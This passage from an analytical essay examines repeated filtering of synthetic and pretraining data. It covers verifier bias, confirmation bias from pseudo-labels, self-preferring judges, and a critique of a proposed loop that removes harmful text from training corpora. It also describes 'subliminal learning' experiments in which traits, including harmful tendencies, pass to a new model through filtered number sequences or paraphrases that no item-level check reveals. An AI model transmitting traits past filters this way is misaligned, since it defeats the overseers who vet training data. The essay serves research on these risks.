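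The radius r sets how strict the verifier is, and σc allows for noise in the label. The verifier's bias is the distance between its centre and the truth, ‖θ\* − θc‖. In each round, the current model labels new inputs, noise is added to the labels, the verifier accepts or rejects each item, and the next model trains only on the accepted ones.

After one round, the new model's expected squared error has three parts:

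- Synthetic variance is the noise from training on a limited number of accepted items, and it shrinks as that number grows.
- Verification variance is what remains of the first model's random error after filtering.
- Verification bias is the error that the verifier introduces by pulling the model towards its own centre.

For each direction in feature space, these add up to approximately

σ² · [ m₂/n₁ + m₁² + (m₁m₃ + m₂²)/μ² ]

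compared with σ²/μ² for the first model. Here n₁ is the number of accepted items per direction, and μ measures how well the original data covered that direction. The numbers m₁ and m₃ are zero if the verifier has no bias in that direction, and m₂ is always between 0 and 1. With an unbiased verifier and plenty of synthetic data, the error therefore falls to m₂² times its old value. With a biased one, the term m₁² remains however much data the model generates.

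The simplest version has only one number to estimate. Say that its true value is 0, that measurements have a standard deviation of 1, and that the first estimate is the average of 25 real measurements, so its expected squared error is 0.04. The verifier accepts synthetic measurements within 2 of its centre c. If the current estimate lies below c, the verifier rejects more low values than high ones, which moves the next estimate up. Near the centre, each round shrinks the distance to c to about 77% of what it was. With q = 0.77ᵗ after t rounds and unlimited synthetic data, the expected squared error is roughly

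c²(1 − q)² + 0.04q²

| Verifier's centre | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unbiased) | 0.040 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.050 | 0.077 | 0.090 |

Yi and colleagues describe the same three long-run outcomes. With an unbiased verifier, the model keeps improving and converges to the truth. With a mildly biased one, it improves at first and then levels off or gets somewhat worse. With a strongly biased one, it ends up worse than it started. Even then it can improve at first, by more than a quarter in the last row of the table, so a good first round doesn't show that a verifier is safe to use repeatedly.

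Their general theorem bounds the distance between the model after k rounds and the verifier's centre:

E‖θ(k) − θc‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ · E‖θ(0) − θc‖² + pσ² · Σⱼ ρ^(2(k−j)−1)/nⱼ

Here ρ is a constant below 1, p is the number of coefficients, nⱼ is the number of accepted items per direction in round j, and the sum runs from j = 0 to k − 1. The first term vanishes over the rounds. The second is sampling noise, which vanishes if the batches keep growing. The true coefficients θ\* don't appear in the bound. A stricter verifier speeds up the model's convergence to θc but doesn't change the limit.

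The proof requires a verifier that rejects errors in both directions. Yi and colleagues show that if the verifier rejects only values that are too high, an estimate of a mean eventually falls below any given level. In the same way, a judge that penalised answers that were too short but never ones that were too long might push a language model towards ever longer answers.

The theorem also assumes a fixed verifier, whereas in many filtering loops the model is its own filter. If the verifier were always centred on the current estimate, it would reject equally many values on both sides, so filtering would not shift the average. Only sampling noise would move the model, with no pull towards the truth or any other fixed point.

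### Tests on regression, digits and news summaries

In simulations with eight coefficients, 100 real examples and 800 synthetic ones, the formula closely predicted when one round would help or hurt. Yi and colleagues then ran 60 rounds with batches growing from 100 to 5,500 items. With a verifier bias of 1, the model converged to the verifier's centre instead of the truth, and it converged faster when the verifier was stricter. With no bias, filtering beat unfiltered retraining throughout.

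For a more realistic test, they trained an image generator on only 500 of MNIST's handwritten digits. A second network, trained to tell real digits from generated ones, scored the generator's new images, and the loop kept the top-scoring 10% for each digit. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. After 40 rounds, the best FID was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the images deteriorated badly.

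The scoring network behind this result had trained on all 60,000 images, 120 times as many as the generator, so its yes-or-no decisions gave the generator information from outside its own training data. With scoring networks trained on fewer real images, the generator stopped improving early or even got worse. When the generator also started with all 60,000 images, filtering prevented the collapse but no longer improved the FID.

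FID missed a problem that showed up in a second measure, the negative ELBO, which is lower when a generator assigns higher probability to real test images. The negative ELBO improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, reaching about 111 after 50 rounds, against 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images. Adding 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 images per round changed how quickly it first improved, but all three runs ended at nearly the same value, as the theorem predicts. Yi and colleagues explain that the verifier favored realistic-looking digits and disproportionately rejected kinds that were hard to generate. As a result, the loop made the digits sharper but less varied.

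They also fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, on an eighth of XSUM, a collection of news articles with short summaries. In each of 15 rounds, the loop kept the 12.5% of generated summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Summaries improved over the first few rounds and then levelled off, while retraining without a filter did not clearly improve them. We can learn little about biased filters from this, because the loop chose summaries by comparing them with human-written ones. The small model may also have levelled off because it had reached its limit.

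### Pseudo-labels can turn random errors into systematic ones

A random error can become systematic if the model trains on it. Suppose a network happens to mistake one picture of a cat for a dog. Another network might not, and a vote among several would correct the error. But if the pseudo-label "dog" goes into the training data, the next version of the same network will assign it again, with higher confidence.

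Arazo, Ortego and colleagues call this confirmation bias in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019). They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a few human labels and replaced the labels of all other images with the network's own predictions after each pass through the data. The network became much more certain of its wrong predictions as training went on.

| Human labels | Error without pseudo-labels | Error with simple pseudo-labels | Error with both remedies |
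|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 19.3% | 11.4% | 6.9% |
| 500 | 43.6% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

The procedure that helped with 4,000 labels seems to have hurt with 500, though the comparison is rough because the first column of errors comes from test images and the other two from validation images. With only 500 human labels, a random batch of 100 images contains about one human-labelled image, so almost nothing in it contradicts the pseudo-labels. The remedies were to put at least 16 human-labelled images in every batch and to train on blends of two images and their labels. The large improvement shows that 500 labels were enough to correct most of the mistakes, provided that training gave them enough weight.

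### Averaging can amplify a bias

Averaging lets a model become more accurate than its labels, but it treats every uncommon label as noise, including correct ones. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives the example of photographs of female healthcare workers that don't show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse. If two thirds of the women are nurses, the most accurate strategy is to answer "nurse" every time. When these answers make up half of the next dataset, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that answered "nurse" at random two thirds of the time would make more mistakes but leave the share at 67%.

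Taori and Hashimoto study what happens when this repeats without any filter. Each round adds m examples with human labels and k examples with the current model's labels to a growing dataset. Let δ be the most by which a model's bias can differ from the bias of its own training data. They prove that the model's bias never moves further from that of the original human data than

[(m + k)/m] · δ

The bound comes from the point where the dataset's drift stops growing. If the dataset has drifted by D, the model's labels have drifted by at most D + δ, and the new human labels haven't drifted. In the worst case, the mixture stays at D when D = [k/(m + k)](D + δ), which gives D = kδ/m. Adding the model's own δ gives the bound, (1 + k/m)δ. The bias can reach 2δ if the model supplies half of the new labels and 5δ if it supplies 80%. With no new human labels, there is no limit.

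The bound stays small if people keep adding labels and δ is small, as it is when a model's outputs resemble random samples from its training data. Some image classifiers behave this way even though they always give their top answer. On a version of CIFAR in which half of the images were dogs, the share of "dog" predictions rose over 90 rounds by only 0.8 percentage points with 80% model labels and 0.3 points with 50% model labels. Accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively because the dataset grew tenfold, so the growing bias would not have been visible from overall accuracy.

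The bound did not usefully limit the bias on imSitu, a set of photographs of people doing things such as cooking. For the activities that Taori and Hashimoto selected, 70% of the labels were "female", but the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. With δ at about 20 points, even the smaller factor of 2 allows the share of "female" predictions to reach 100%. After 16 rounds, the share was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the labels, and 95% when it supplied 50%. In activities where most labels were "male", the bias towards "male" grew.

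They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences. The human texts contained 0.1 quotation marks on average. With beam search, which looks for the most probable text, the model's average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the bound because beam search doesn't behave like sampling. With sampling, it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. Toxic text was already less common in the model's output than in the human texts, and with beam search its share fell further, from 14.5% to about 11.5%, so a loop can also amplify a difference that people welcome.

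### Do judges prefer their own mistakes?

Language models often judge their own answers more favourably than other judges do. The higher ratings may be partly deserved, since a strong model's answers often are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies didn't separate bias from real differences in quality.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how different models, acting as judges, rank the same answer to a medical question. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, but Qwen still ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so most of it must come from the text of the answers. The judges also favoured answers from their own model family about as much as they favoured their own, so a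 panel of related models wouldn't cancel the bias.

Other studies disagree on how common the bias is. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports self-preference in every model tested as a judge of text about images. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), 8 of 20 judges favoured their own answers, 9 marked them down, and 3 showed no measurable bias either way.

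None of this shows directly that a filtering loop would go wrong. If all the answers come from the same model and the loop keeps the 30% with the highest scores, adding the same bonus to every score doesn't change which answers it keeps. The bonus does harm only if it is larger for the model's typical mistakes than for its correct answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues that connects self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. A model's systematic errors are unsurprising to it, so they would get a large bonus, but so would many of its correct answers. Finding out whether the errors get a larger bonus would require measuring the acceptance rates of both, as in the example with 80% and 90%.

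### Errors that no single item reveals

A filter can also miss a problem because no individual item contains it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, removed anything that wasn't a number, and trained another copy of the model on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the copy then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Harmful tendencies spread through numbers in the same way.

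Gisler and colleagues found the effect in ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects. A second model discarded any paraphrase that wasn't almost perfectly faithful. Training a new copy on the rest raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 points and for eagles by 11.1, compared with training on paraphrases from a model without the instruction. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. But the effect was small for elephants and wolves, and for owls it could have been chance.

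A model can pass on a trait without writing any of the data. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tested a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that only selects items from an existing dataset. Each item consists of a prompt p, a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. If s is an instruction that describes the trait and π is the probability the model assigns to an answer, the item's score is

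w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

A high score means the instruction makes the preferred answer relatively more likely. Training on the highest-scoring items can give a new model the trait, even though no item mentions it. The experimenters selected for the trait on purpose, but a filter that already has a trait might favour such items to some extent without any instruction. Checking each kept item for errors wouldn't reveal this preference.

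Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by training a small add-on, whose capacity depends on a number called its rank. They found the strongest effect at medium ranks and none when they trained all of the model's weights. The effect also largely disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instruction before a conversation, differed between training and testing.

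Feng, Springer and colleagues showed that the peak at medium ranks came from using learning rates that didn't suit every rank. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest one. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a model with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all weights trained. Training all the weights required orders of magnitude more data than a rank-2 add-on to produce the effect, so the 3% doesn't show that full training is safe on a large corpus. More unique examples strengthened the effect, as did penalties that keep the weights close to their starting values. Low ranks and these penalties favour simple solutions, which may be why they help a trait spread, but they are also standard ways to keep a model from memorising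 random errors.

In repeated training, the trait has so far faded instead of growing. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to prefer owls. They then trained ten generations, each a fresh copy of the original model, on number sequences from the one before. The share of answers to questions about animals that mentioned owls fell from 100% to 55.6% after one generation and to 21.1% after ten. The results come from three chains, two of which they chose because more of their data passed the filter. Without the usual system prompt, the last generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activations were still shifted toward those of the owl-preferring models, so a test of behaviour alone could have missed the trait.

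Vo and colleagues' filter checked only that the text consisted of numbers, so it gave the trait no advantage. In the opening example, the systematic error grew because that example's filter accepted it more often than correct answers. Vo and colleagues' experiments don't show what would happen if each generation also chose the next generation's data and preferred items that fit the trait.

### Would AI-refined training data converge on good values?

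Alignment researchers disagree about how shared errors would affect a loop meant to improve a model's values. One proposal is to train a language model on a huge synthetic dataset in which AI systems always act for the good of humanity. People would still appear with all their faults, but an AI would add comments pointing out selfish or harmful behaviour. The first dataset would contain mistakes, but the model trained on it would help correct them for the next model, which would do the same for its successor.

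People who expect convergence argue that the first model's values need to be only roughly right. If the model cares about people's well-being and understands that its creators may have made mistakes, it has a reason to look for flaws in its own values and fix them. Every model that starts close enough to good values would then move closer to them. Supporters also argue that language models have already learned a great deal about what people want. They expect a model to learn the general idea behind billions of examples instead of the particular mistakes in them.

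Critics reply that people's mistakes about values are often predictable. A model that learns to predict human judgments well will learn these mistakes too, because doing so makes its predictions more accurate. Having copies of the model check each other's work wouldn't help much, since they would all have learned from the same flawed data. For the same reason, the model would be unusually bad at finding the errors it is supposed to correct. Critics accept that a model might learn the intended idea anyway, but its generalisation would then have to correct for the errors in the data.

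Supporters concede that shared errors weaken cross-checking, but argue that every method that relies on human feedback has this problem and that the first round doesn't have to be perfect. Some researchers prefer to have people oversee an AI that accepts correction, so that its values don't have to be right from the start. This creates a different risk by leaving a few people in control of a very powerful system.

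The theorem of Yi and colleagues supports part of each argument. A loop can have a basin of attraction, and repeated filtering can move a poor model far from where it started. But with a fixed verifier, the loop converges to the verifier's centre, wherever that is. When the model revises its own values, the centre moves with the model, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the loop converges.

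Supporters therefore need a model that not only starts out nearly right but also accepts the shared mistakes less often than sound judgments when it reviews its training data. This is possible if the mistakes contradict other things the model has learned. For example, a model whose labels call huskies wolves might still detect the error after training on an encyclopedia. In mathematics, researchers can compare the two acceptance rates using an answer key. For values, the closest substitute is human judgment, which critics expect to contain the same mistakes.

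## Can the loop remove harmful text from a pretraining corpus?

A language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a collection of web pages, books and other text that can run to hundreds of millions of documents. Developers often filter this corpus for harmful content before training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering out sexual content and personal data. Robin Young, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, proposes in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (2026) to do this repeatedly:

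1. Train a model on the current corpus, starting with the unfiltered one.
2. Have the model score every document in that corpus for harm, following a written constitution that specifies which content is acceptable.
3. Keep only the documents that score below a fixed threshold, and return to step 1 with the smaller corpus.

The loop ends at what Young calls a self-consistent corpus, one in which a model trained on the corpus accepts every document.

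Filtering harmful text out of the pretraining corpus is attractive because safety training after pretraining is fragile. Users can persuade models to ignore it, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken it, but a model can't easily reveal what it never learned. Young cites a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which one pass of filtering reduced harmful capabilities by 33% while preserving general performance. A first model, trained on raw web text, should catch slurs and direct instructions for violence. A second model has seen less of this material and may detect subtler cases. Young also argues that models learn almost nothing useful from gore and racist rhetoric, so the early rounds should remove little of value. Only later rounds would have to deal with dual-use text, such as chemistry that helps both researchers and weapon makers.

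The loop could also make AI easier to oversee. Reviewers could read a random sample of the final corpus, whereas nobody can reliably read a model's values from its weights. Researchers could also compare scores between rounds. If a document scores 0.4 in the first round and 0.6 in the second, the two models have interpreted the same constitution differently, and researchers can look for the reason. Even one round would produce a score for every document in the corpus.

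Young acknowledges that reading documents one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. A chemistry textbook, a hardware catalogue and a logistics tutorial might each pass review but together enable a dangerous synthesis. Filtering may even concentrate the risk in such combinations, because it removes the documents that are obviously harmful by themselves.

The paper reports no experiment. Young lacked the infrastructure for one and asks others to run five to ten rounds with a medium-sized model. For now, the case for the loop rests on a few short theorems and evidence from single rounds of filtering.

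### What the theorems guarantee

Young proves that the corpus stops changing after at most as many rounds as it has documents, because each round only removes documents and a finite corpus can't shrink forever. But the proof doesn't establish which documents remain. An empty corpus is also self-consistent, because it contains no documents for a model to reject.

The limit on the number of rounds also holds only if training on the same corpus always produces the same model. Real training involves chance, so a new run might reject a few borderline documents that the last one accepted. If every document had a 1% chance of rejection in each round, only 37% of the corpus would survive 100 rounds, and the loop would eventually delete everything.

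The second result is that if each round removes a fraction p of the remaining harmful documents, the share left after n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 80%, 1,000 harmful documents fall to 200, then 40, then 8. Young concludes that the loop works even if the filter never improves.

The formula is correct, but it requires much more than a filter of constant quality. If the second model were identical to the first, it would give each document the same score as before and remove nothing more. To remove another 80%, the second model has to catch most of what the first one missed. The two models share an architecture, a constitution and most of their training data, so they will probably miss many of the same documents.

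Suppose a corpus has 1,000 harmful and 19,000 good documents. Every model misses the same 150 harmful documents and catches about 94% of the other harmful ones, so the first round still removes 80% of the harmful documents. Each model also wrongly rejects 5% of the remaining good documents, and these false rejects differ from model to model.

| | Harmful documents | Good documents | Contamination |
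|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 19,000 | 5.00% |
| After round 1 | 200 | 18,050 | 1.10% |
| After round 2 | 153 | 17,148 | 0.88% |
| After round 3 | 150 | 16,290 | 0.91% |
| After round 5 | 150 | 14,702 | 1.01% |

The formula predicts less than one harmful document after five rounds, but in this example 150 remain. Only 77% of the good text is left, and contamination has been rising since round 3. The first round removed 800 harmful documents and 950 good ones, the second removed 47 harmful and about 900 good, and the third removed 3 harmful and about 860 good.

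Young expects diminishing returns but replies that two rounds can still be much better than one. If the first round catches 80% of the harmful text and the second catches half of the rest, 90% is gone. The calculation is correct, but it leaves out the good text that the second round removes. For the loop to work well, each new model has to catch harmful documents that the previous one missed and still keep the good documents that the previous one kept. Chance differences between models would lead the new one to catch some of the missed harmful documents, but also to remove some of the good ones.

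One remedy is to score the whole original corpus in every round, as Nguyen and colleagues did with image labels, so that good documents removed earlier can be restored. The proof of convergence would no longer apply, because the filtered corpus could grow as well as shrink.

Young's third result is supposed to limit the loss of useful text. Let H be the set of harmful documents, U the set of useful ones and B the dual-use documents that belong to both. S is the share of harmful documents that the filter removes, and K is the share of useful documents that it keeps. The theorem states that for any filtered corpus

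K ≥ 1 − S · |B|/|U|

The theorem is false. Suppose a corpus has 100 harmful and 1,000 useful documents, with 50 dual-use documents counted in both groups, and a filter removes exactly those 50. Half of the harmful documents are gone, so S = 0.5, and by the theorem at least 1 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 97.5% of the useful documents should remain. But only 950 of the 1,000 remain, or 95%.

The mistake is in the step that is supposed to cover the worst case. The proof multiplies the number of removed harmful documents, S|H|, by |B|/|H|, the average share of harmful documents that are dual-use. This gives the expected loss if the filter removes harmful documents at random. In the worst case, all the removed documents are dual-use until none are left. For a filter that removes only harmful documents, the correct bound is

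K ≥ 1 − min(S|H|, |B|)/|U|

which gives 95% in the example.

Even this version leaves out false rejects. Young's theorem would imply that an empty corpus keeps 95% of the useful text, because an empty corpus has S = 1. False rejects could account for most of the useful text that the loop removes. If each round wrongly rejected 5% of the 950 useful and harmless documents, the loop would lose 215 of them in five rounds, more than four times the number of dual-use documents.

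Young also suggests a gentler version that changes how often documents appear in training instead of deleting them. The model compares pairs of documents and says which one a model should rather learn from. If w is the share of comparisons that document d wins, its probability of being drawn changes according to

pₙ₊₁(d) ∝ pₙ(d) · w(Mₙ, d)

Dual-use text could then stay in the corpus at a low weight. But the weights multiply from round to round. If two documents start with equal weights and one keeps winning 60% of its comparisons while the other wins 40%, the first is 7.6 times as likely to be drawn after five rounds and 58 times as likely after ten. So the method has a mild effect for a few rounds but eventually acts much like deletion. Its lasting advantage over deletion is that a later model can restore a document whose weight has become small.

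### How much does one pass leave behind?

One filtering pass can already remove most of the text that teaches dangerous technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. They filtered the text to keep models from learning facts related to biological weapons. Their simplest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which another language model had extracted from relevant scientific papers. A more careful version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which could approve them for training.

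They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about this knowledge, where random guessing scores about 25%. One test lists all four answers in the prompt. The other presents each answer separately and takes the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. The table also gives the average score on four general benchmarks. For the last row, they used the classifier only in the final stage of pretraining, on a smaller set of selected text.

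| Filter | Four answers shown | Answers scored separately | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, then classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models still had less knowledge than the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of further training on relevant papers. Safety methods applied after pretraining failed much sooner.

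The word list caught about 98% of the harmful documents in a labelled test set, so a second round would have had little left to find. Its false rejects were the bigger problem, since only 44% to 58% of the test documents it flagged were on the unwanted topics. That share was probably lower on ordinary web text. The list removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. When O'Brien and colleagues had the classifier review these and remove only those it rated more likely than not to be harmful, the total fell to 0.94%. By the classifier's estimate, about eight in nine of the list's removals were unnecessary.

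These mistakes do surprisingly little harm. In a blog post about *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI concludes that filtering too little is a more common concern than filtering too much. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also reports comparable scores on capability tests for models trained on filtered text, after a keyword filter meant to remove discussion of AI flagged 9.30% of the corpus. In both cases the researchers replaced the removed documents with other text or repeated what was left, so the models still trained on the same amount of text.

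But a loss that is harmless in one round may do harm when repeated. If every round removed 8.42% of the corpus, 64% would remain after five. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested filters meant to remove low-quality text from a pool of about 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words). A large enough model, trained for long enough, did better on the whole pool than on any of the five filtered versions, so even poor text can be worth keeping when computing power is plentiful and text is scarce.

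Removing only the harmful parts of a document does less damage to a model's useful knowledge than removing the whole document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, became as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to training with only about 1/30 of the computing power. When both methods reduced medical knowledge equally, token filtering did less harm to the model's knowledge of biology.

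They also flipped some of the filter's decisions at random, and even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A poor filter could still work if it removed anything that looked even slightly medical. This deleted nearly all the medical text and much of the rest, but a large enough model could learn the other subjects from what remained. Such strict filtering did make the models worse on non-medical text.

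Developers could therefore lower the threshold in the first round instead of running a second, which would be simpler. A fair test of Young's loop would compare it with a single strict pass that removes the same amount of text. The single pass would also use much less compute. O'Brien and colleagues spent less than 1% of their training compute on filtering, because a small classifier read only the flagged documents. In Young's loop, the full model reads everything. By O'Brien and colleagues' measurements, this would add about 24% to the compute for each training run, so five rounds and a final model would take about as much compute as seven runs.

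Filtering seems to work less well against harmful behaviour than against harmful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. These models weren't consistently harder to retrain for harmful purposes than models trained on unfiltered text, and a series of examples in the prompt could still make them misbehave. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that technical knowledge depends on precise facts from a few documents, while a model can be abusive or comply with a harmful request without knowing any particular facts.

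This complicates Young's proposal. Young expects the loop to remove rhetoric and abuse easily in the first rounds, but removing them may bring little lasting benefit. Filtering has worked best on technical knowledge, where Young expects the hardest trade-offs.

### Does cleaner training make a better judge of harm?

A second round is useful only if the new model catches something the old one missed. Young offers two reasons to expect this. Discussion of harmful content would remain in the corpus even without the content itself, and open abuse should be unusual to a model trained on encyclopedias and textbooks. Young acknowledges that a model may need to be trained on harmful text to recognise it, in which case the filter could get worse each round.

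For toxic language, the experiments mostly support this second possibility. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered text. They scored each document's toxicity with an existing classifier and removed documents above various thresholds. They then fine-tuned every model on labelled examples and tested how well it identified toxic text. Models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic language but were the worst at identifying toxic text. An inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents, gave the best results on every identification test.

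Fine-tuning didn't make up for the missing toxic text. A model in Young's loop would probably also need fine-tuning before it could apply a constitution, because a freshly pretrained model only continues text.

Less training data can't be the whole explanation. Removing low-quality text improved toxicity identification by about 2%, even though the strictest quality filter discarded more than half of the corpus. The same contrast appeared in question answering. The table shows how average scores changed compared with training on the whole corpus.

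| Documents removed | Share of corpus left | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |
| Most toxic, mild filter | 98% | +0.2% |
| Most toxic, strict filter | 61% | −2.7% |
| Lowest quality, mild filter | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality, strict filter | 46% | +0.7% |

Filtering can make a corpus less toxic but lower its average text quality. Longpre and colleagues found that toxic documents had higher text quality on average than non-toxic ones, partly because books often contain strong language and sexual content. A loop that removed spam might well improve its own filter, while one that removed insults might damage it.

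In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added harmful text to the training data instead of removing it. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and added posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive content, up to as much as 25% of the data. Toxicity detection improved steadily as they added more. They also trained simple classifiers to separate toxic from harmless text using the models' internal activations. The classifiers were about 0.9 percentage points more accurate on average with 25% 4chan data than with none.

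That difference is small given how much 4chan data was added, and the models trained on that data had also seen more text in total. But the number of very accurate classifiers grew too. Li and colleagues suggest that a model's representation of a rare concept overlaps with those of unrelated concepts. In a small artificial experiment, the overlap shrank as they added examples of the rare concept.

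Toxic training data also made the finished model easier to correct by shifting its activations away from toxicity as it generates text. The results below compare models trained with and without 4chan data, with toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100. A lower prediction loss means the model predicts ordinary text better.

| Training data and steering | Toxicity, first test | Toxicity, second test | Prediction loss |
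|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no steering | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, no steering | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |

Before steering, the model trained with 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After steering, it did better than the clean model on all three measures. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again, but they were still less toxic than the steered clean model. So a loop that removed all toxic text could produce a model that is a worse filter and harder to correct.

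The evidence is more favourable when the loop removes a subject instead of a tone. Rathi and Radford's models, trained with medical tokens removed, could still tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as an unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models grew. After further training, they also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. Rathi and Radford think this is easy because a model only has to notice words it hasn't learned. Toxic text mostly uses words that also occur in harmless text, so a model can't recognise it the same way.

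O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models did much better on biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A filter always has the document as input, so it may be able to judge text about facts it never learned.

But recognising a subject is easier than making the finer distinctions that later rounds of Young's loop would depend on. Rathi and Radford's filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease because both were unfamiliar. Similarly, a model that had lost most of its knowledge of virology might still recognise a virology paper but be unable to tell vaccine research from work on making a virus more dangerous, so it would have to accept or reject both.

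Rathi and Radford also ran an experiment that resembles one round of a filtering loop. A small model with 13 million parameters labelled text as medical or not, and a larger one with 224 million learned from these labels. The larger model became more accurate than the small one when the labels applied to single tokens, but was consistently less accurate when they applied to whole documents. This may be because a document contains hundreds of tokens, so token labels give the larger model many more chances to average out mistakes. Young's loop works with whole documents, although its models would learn from the accepted text and not directly from the labels.

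No one seems to have published a test of several rounds on harmful text. The closest is the image-caption loop of Nicolicioiu and colleagues, whose filter probably improved once, but mismatched captions are a different problem from harmful documents. Researchers could run a first test of Young's main assumption without a new pretraining run, because O'Brien and colleagues released filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model. They could fine-tune both to recognise the unwanted papers and compare their errors on the same documents. If the filtered model caught fewer of the unwanted papers, a second round would start with a worse filter than the first.

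### Who loses text to false rejects?

Harm filters make mistakes about some groups more often than others. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven common filters on web text that mentioned people listed in Wikidata, a public database. The figures below show how many of the sentences about each group were removed by four of the filters. "Postcolonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

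| Filter | Western men | Postcolonial men | Western women | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| List of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality filter (similarity to web pages shared on Reddit) | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The sexual-word list removed almost twice as large a share of sentences about Western women as of sentences about Western men, and the toxicity classifier removed three times as large a share. The quality filter had the opposite bias and removed far more text overall, so a full set of filters might not leave women underrepresented. Stranisci and Hardmeier didn't check each removed sentence, and some were presumably harmful, so these differences don't directly measure false rejects.

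For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) had two linguistics students read 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of those that pretraining filters had flagged, including one that describes a drag queen in a film as a stand-in for the activist Sylvia Rivera. The figure probably overstates how often filters are wrong, because Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because automated systems disagreed on them. The students also agreed with each other only moderately after correcting for chance.

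The larger audit compared how often systems flagged sentences mentioning different groups, using only those that at least one of four filters had flagged. In this set, the list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Three language models built to detect harmful text showed similar gaps, even though companies and researchers on different continents had developed them. The list of slurs flagged sentences mentioning transgender people slightly less often, because it contains few words associated with them.

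The similar gaps suggest that replacing one model with another in the loop won't necessarily correct a bias. A word list would remove nothing new in a second round, but a series of new models could remove more each time. If every round removed 4.2% of the remaining sentences about one group and 2.3% of those about another, five rounds would remove 19% and 11% in total.

The gap could also widen faster than this. Young hopes that a model trained on clean text will recognise harmful text because it is unusual. But once earlier rounds have removed much of the text about a small group, ordinary sentences about that group become unusual too, and the next model may reject more of them.

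## How can developers check the error rate and keep the loop from drifting?

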